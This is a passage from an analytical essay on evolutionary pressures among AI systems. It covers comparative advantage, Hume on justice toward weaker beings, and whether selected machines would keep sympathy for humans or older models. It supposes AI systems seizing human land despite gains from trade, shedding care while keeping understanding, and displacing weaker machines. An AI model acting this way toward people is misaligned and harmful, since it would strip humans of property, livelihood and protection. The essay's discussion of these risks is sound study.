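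Today's AI systems don't pass from parents to children in any consistent way. A company releases a model to millions of unrelated users at once, and the model's future depends little on whether any one family has children. In this respect, AI systems spread more like an infectious disease. Suppose an AI system has a trait that reduces the number of children a family has by 10%. If the system passes only to those children, it loses 10% of its copies. If the trait also gets it into one extra household for every ten it occupies, the number of copies stays the same, and if it spreads further than that, the number grows. An app that kept its users so occupied that they had fewer children could spread in this way.

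Being created by humans wouldn't guarantee that an AI lineage would be friendly to them either. Rainey gives the example of transmissible cancers, which infect dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. These cancers began as cells in one animal's body and became separate lineages that spread from host to host, harming the species they came from.

Even a combined lineage might not amount to a combined mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) treats this as a separate question and asks what further organisation a human and an AI would need to become one cognitive individual. Without that organisation, the two could share a fate but still have separate minds that disagree about how to live.

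### Trade between unequal partners

Economists have a more hopeful argument about the weak. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 1,000 designs or carry out 100 inspections, while a person can manage one design or one inspection. The AI then gives up ten designs for each inspection it does, and the person gives up one. If they trade at five designs per inspection, the person gets five designs for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI gives up five designs for an inspection instead of ten. Both are better off, even though the AI inspects a hundred times faster.

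This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee the person a living. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for $1 an hour, 100 inspections are worth $1, and nobody will pay a person more than one cent for an hour's work. The person still gains more by trading than by working alone, just as there was always some wage at which a horse could have stayed in work. But if computing power is scarce and an hour of the AI's time sells for $2,000, the person's inspection could be worth up to $20. Human wages would then depend on how quickly machines could make more machines, and on whether the new ones used land and energy that people needed for food.

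People could also live on income from what they own. Someone with shares in a data centre doesn't need to be better than the machines at anything. This is a major difference between people and horses, which owned no property, but it lasts only if people's property is secure.

The theory of comparative advantage compares trade only with having no dealings at all, not with robbery. If a machine earns $1,000 a year by trading with a village but could earn $50,000 by building on the village's land, the gains from trade are no reason to leave the land alone. The villagers need some other protection, such as laws the machine can't or doesn't want to break.

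Machines might want to keep property laws because they need them to deal with each other. If one group of owners can lose everything, other owners may worry that they will be next. That worry gives people some security. But societies have often respected property among insiders while taking it from outsiders, as European colonists did in the Americas.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Ants could do plenty of useful jobs, such as cleaning or repairing things in places too small for a hand, but nobody can explain the jobs to them or strike a bargain. People can talk to AI systems, so this obstacle wouldn't keep superintelligent machines from trading with people. Her point weakens the comparison sometimes made between how people treat ants and how such machines would treat people. It also weakens Hendrycks's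 comparison with ravens, but the one-cent wage would still be a problem.

### Justice, humanity and scarcity

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind to resist or to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not bind people towards them, and the creatures could own no property. For Hume, justice was a set of rules that people keep because they are useful among beings who can help and hurt each other.

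Many philosophers reject Hume's claim as an account of what is right, because people owe justice to babies and to severely disabled adults, who can't retaliate either. It is more persuasive as a prediction about which rules will survive when one side stops needing them. Gentle treatment then depends on the stronger side's feelings. Hume wrote that Europeans, tempted by their superiority over Native Americans, had thrown off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity.

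Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell are more optimistic. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that human moral psychology is flexible and responds to conditions in early life and in society. They reject the view that evolution has left people able to care only about their own group. People tend to develop an exclusive morality where outsiders seem to bring disease, violence or competition for scarce resources. Where these threats ease, people can extend concern to strangers, foreigners and animals. Buchanan and Powell's main examples include the abolition of slavery and the growth of human rights.

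Their account suggests that secure, well-supplied machines with human-like minds might treat people well. In an ecosystem scenario, however, machines would keep multiplying until resources were scarce again, and their rivals would be a constant threat. Concern for outsiders shrinks under those conditions. Intense selection may therefore be hard to combine with the conditions that allow machines to care about people, unless someone limits how fast machines reproduce.

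Farmed animals are a difficult case for this theory. Rich countries became safer and more humane in many ways during the twentieth century, but over the same period they moved most of their chickens and pigs into intensive farms. Safety apparently makes wider concern possible without ensuring it, especially when exploitation is profitable and out of sight. Hendrycks similarly remarks that few people consider that they might turn out to be a cow when they try John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it.

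### Whether human-like minds would bring sympathy

A machine modelled closely on a human mind, such as one of Bostrom's uploads, would presumably start out with human sympathy as well as human ambition. Language models have learned from writing full of kindness, loyalty, contempt and revenge, and can reproduce any of them. Human-like feelings could therefore make machines gentler than selection alone would, but they could also make them crueller, since a machine with no feelings about people has no reason to humiliate them.

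Animals often care for others that Hamilton's rule would not favour. Many birds feed any chick in their nest, because this is simpler than working out which chicks are related to them, and for most of their history the chick was nearly always their own. Cuckoos take advantage of this. Human parental feeling probably extends to pets in a similar way. An AI system with a general tendency to help anyone in distress might also help people, even if the tendency spread only because it was useful among AI systems.

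Such a tendency can last as long as it doesn't put those who have it at too great a disadvantage. Some birds that cuckoos have exploited for many generations now recognise cuckoo eggs and throw them out. Machines under strong selection could likewise come to distinguish beings whose welfare benefits them from those whose welfare doesn't, and a capable machine would find this much easier than a bird does. A machine that valued its own sympathy might refuse to make the distinction, as many people refuse to calculate what their friends are worth to them. It would then be in the same position as the lineage that grows by 9%.

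How machines shaped by selection would treat weaker beings depends largely on whether care for others is tied to a trait that selection favors. Understanding what others feel is useful to a nurse, a salesman and a swindler, so selection is likely to preserve it. Wanting others to be well is a different trait. If the two are closely connected in artificial minds, care could survive because understanding is useful. If developers or the machines themselves can separate them, care could disappear while understanding remains. Researchers could test how closely they are connected in current models by training one trait up or down and measuring the other.

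### When the weaker side is also a machine

The same analysis applies when the weaker side is another machine. A powerful AI system would exist alongside older models, small models and limited copies of itself, and some of them would be in a worse position than people. An outdated model needs the same chips and electricity that its stronger rival could use, whereas a person needs food and a place to live. The more closely two types' needs overlap, the stronger the pressure for one to displace the other. An old model also has no savings, and the law doesn't recognise it as a person.

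Copies of the powerful system are the exception, because kin selection favours helping them. But it favours them as a lineage, so it also favours sacrificing a weak copy whenever a strong one could make better use of its memory. In ants, high relatedness goes together with workers that never reproduce and may die defending the nest.

Weaker machines might have better prospects than people in one respect, because a stronger system could upgrade them or merge them into itself. That would count as care only if something the weaker system valued remained afterwards.

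Hendrycks adds that unrestrained evolution would be bad for the machines too. Arms races among animals have produced claws, shells and toxins, often without leaving any species better off than its ancestors. If AI systems can suffer, permanent conflict among them could cause a great deal of suffering, even for those that were winning.

For now, people are usually the stronger side. They decide which AI systems run, what work they do and when to delete them, and most of these systems have no way to make anyone feel their resentment. If any of them have experiences that matter, they are in the position of Hume's creatures, whose treatment depends on human kindness. Companies that compete on price have the same reason to cut back on that kindness as the machines in the growth example.
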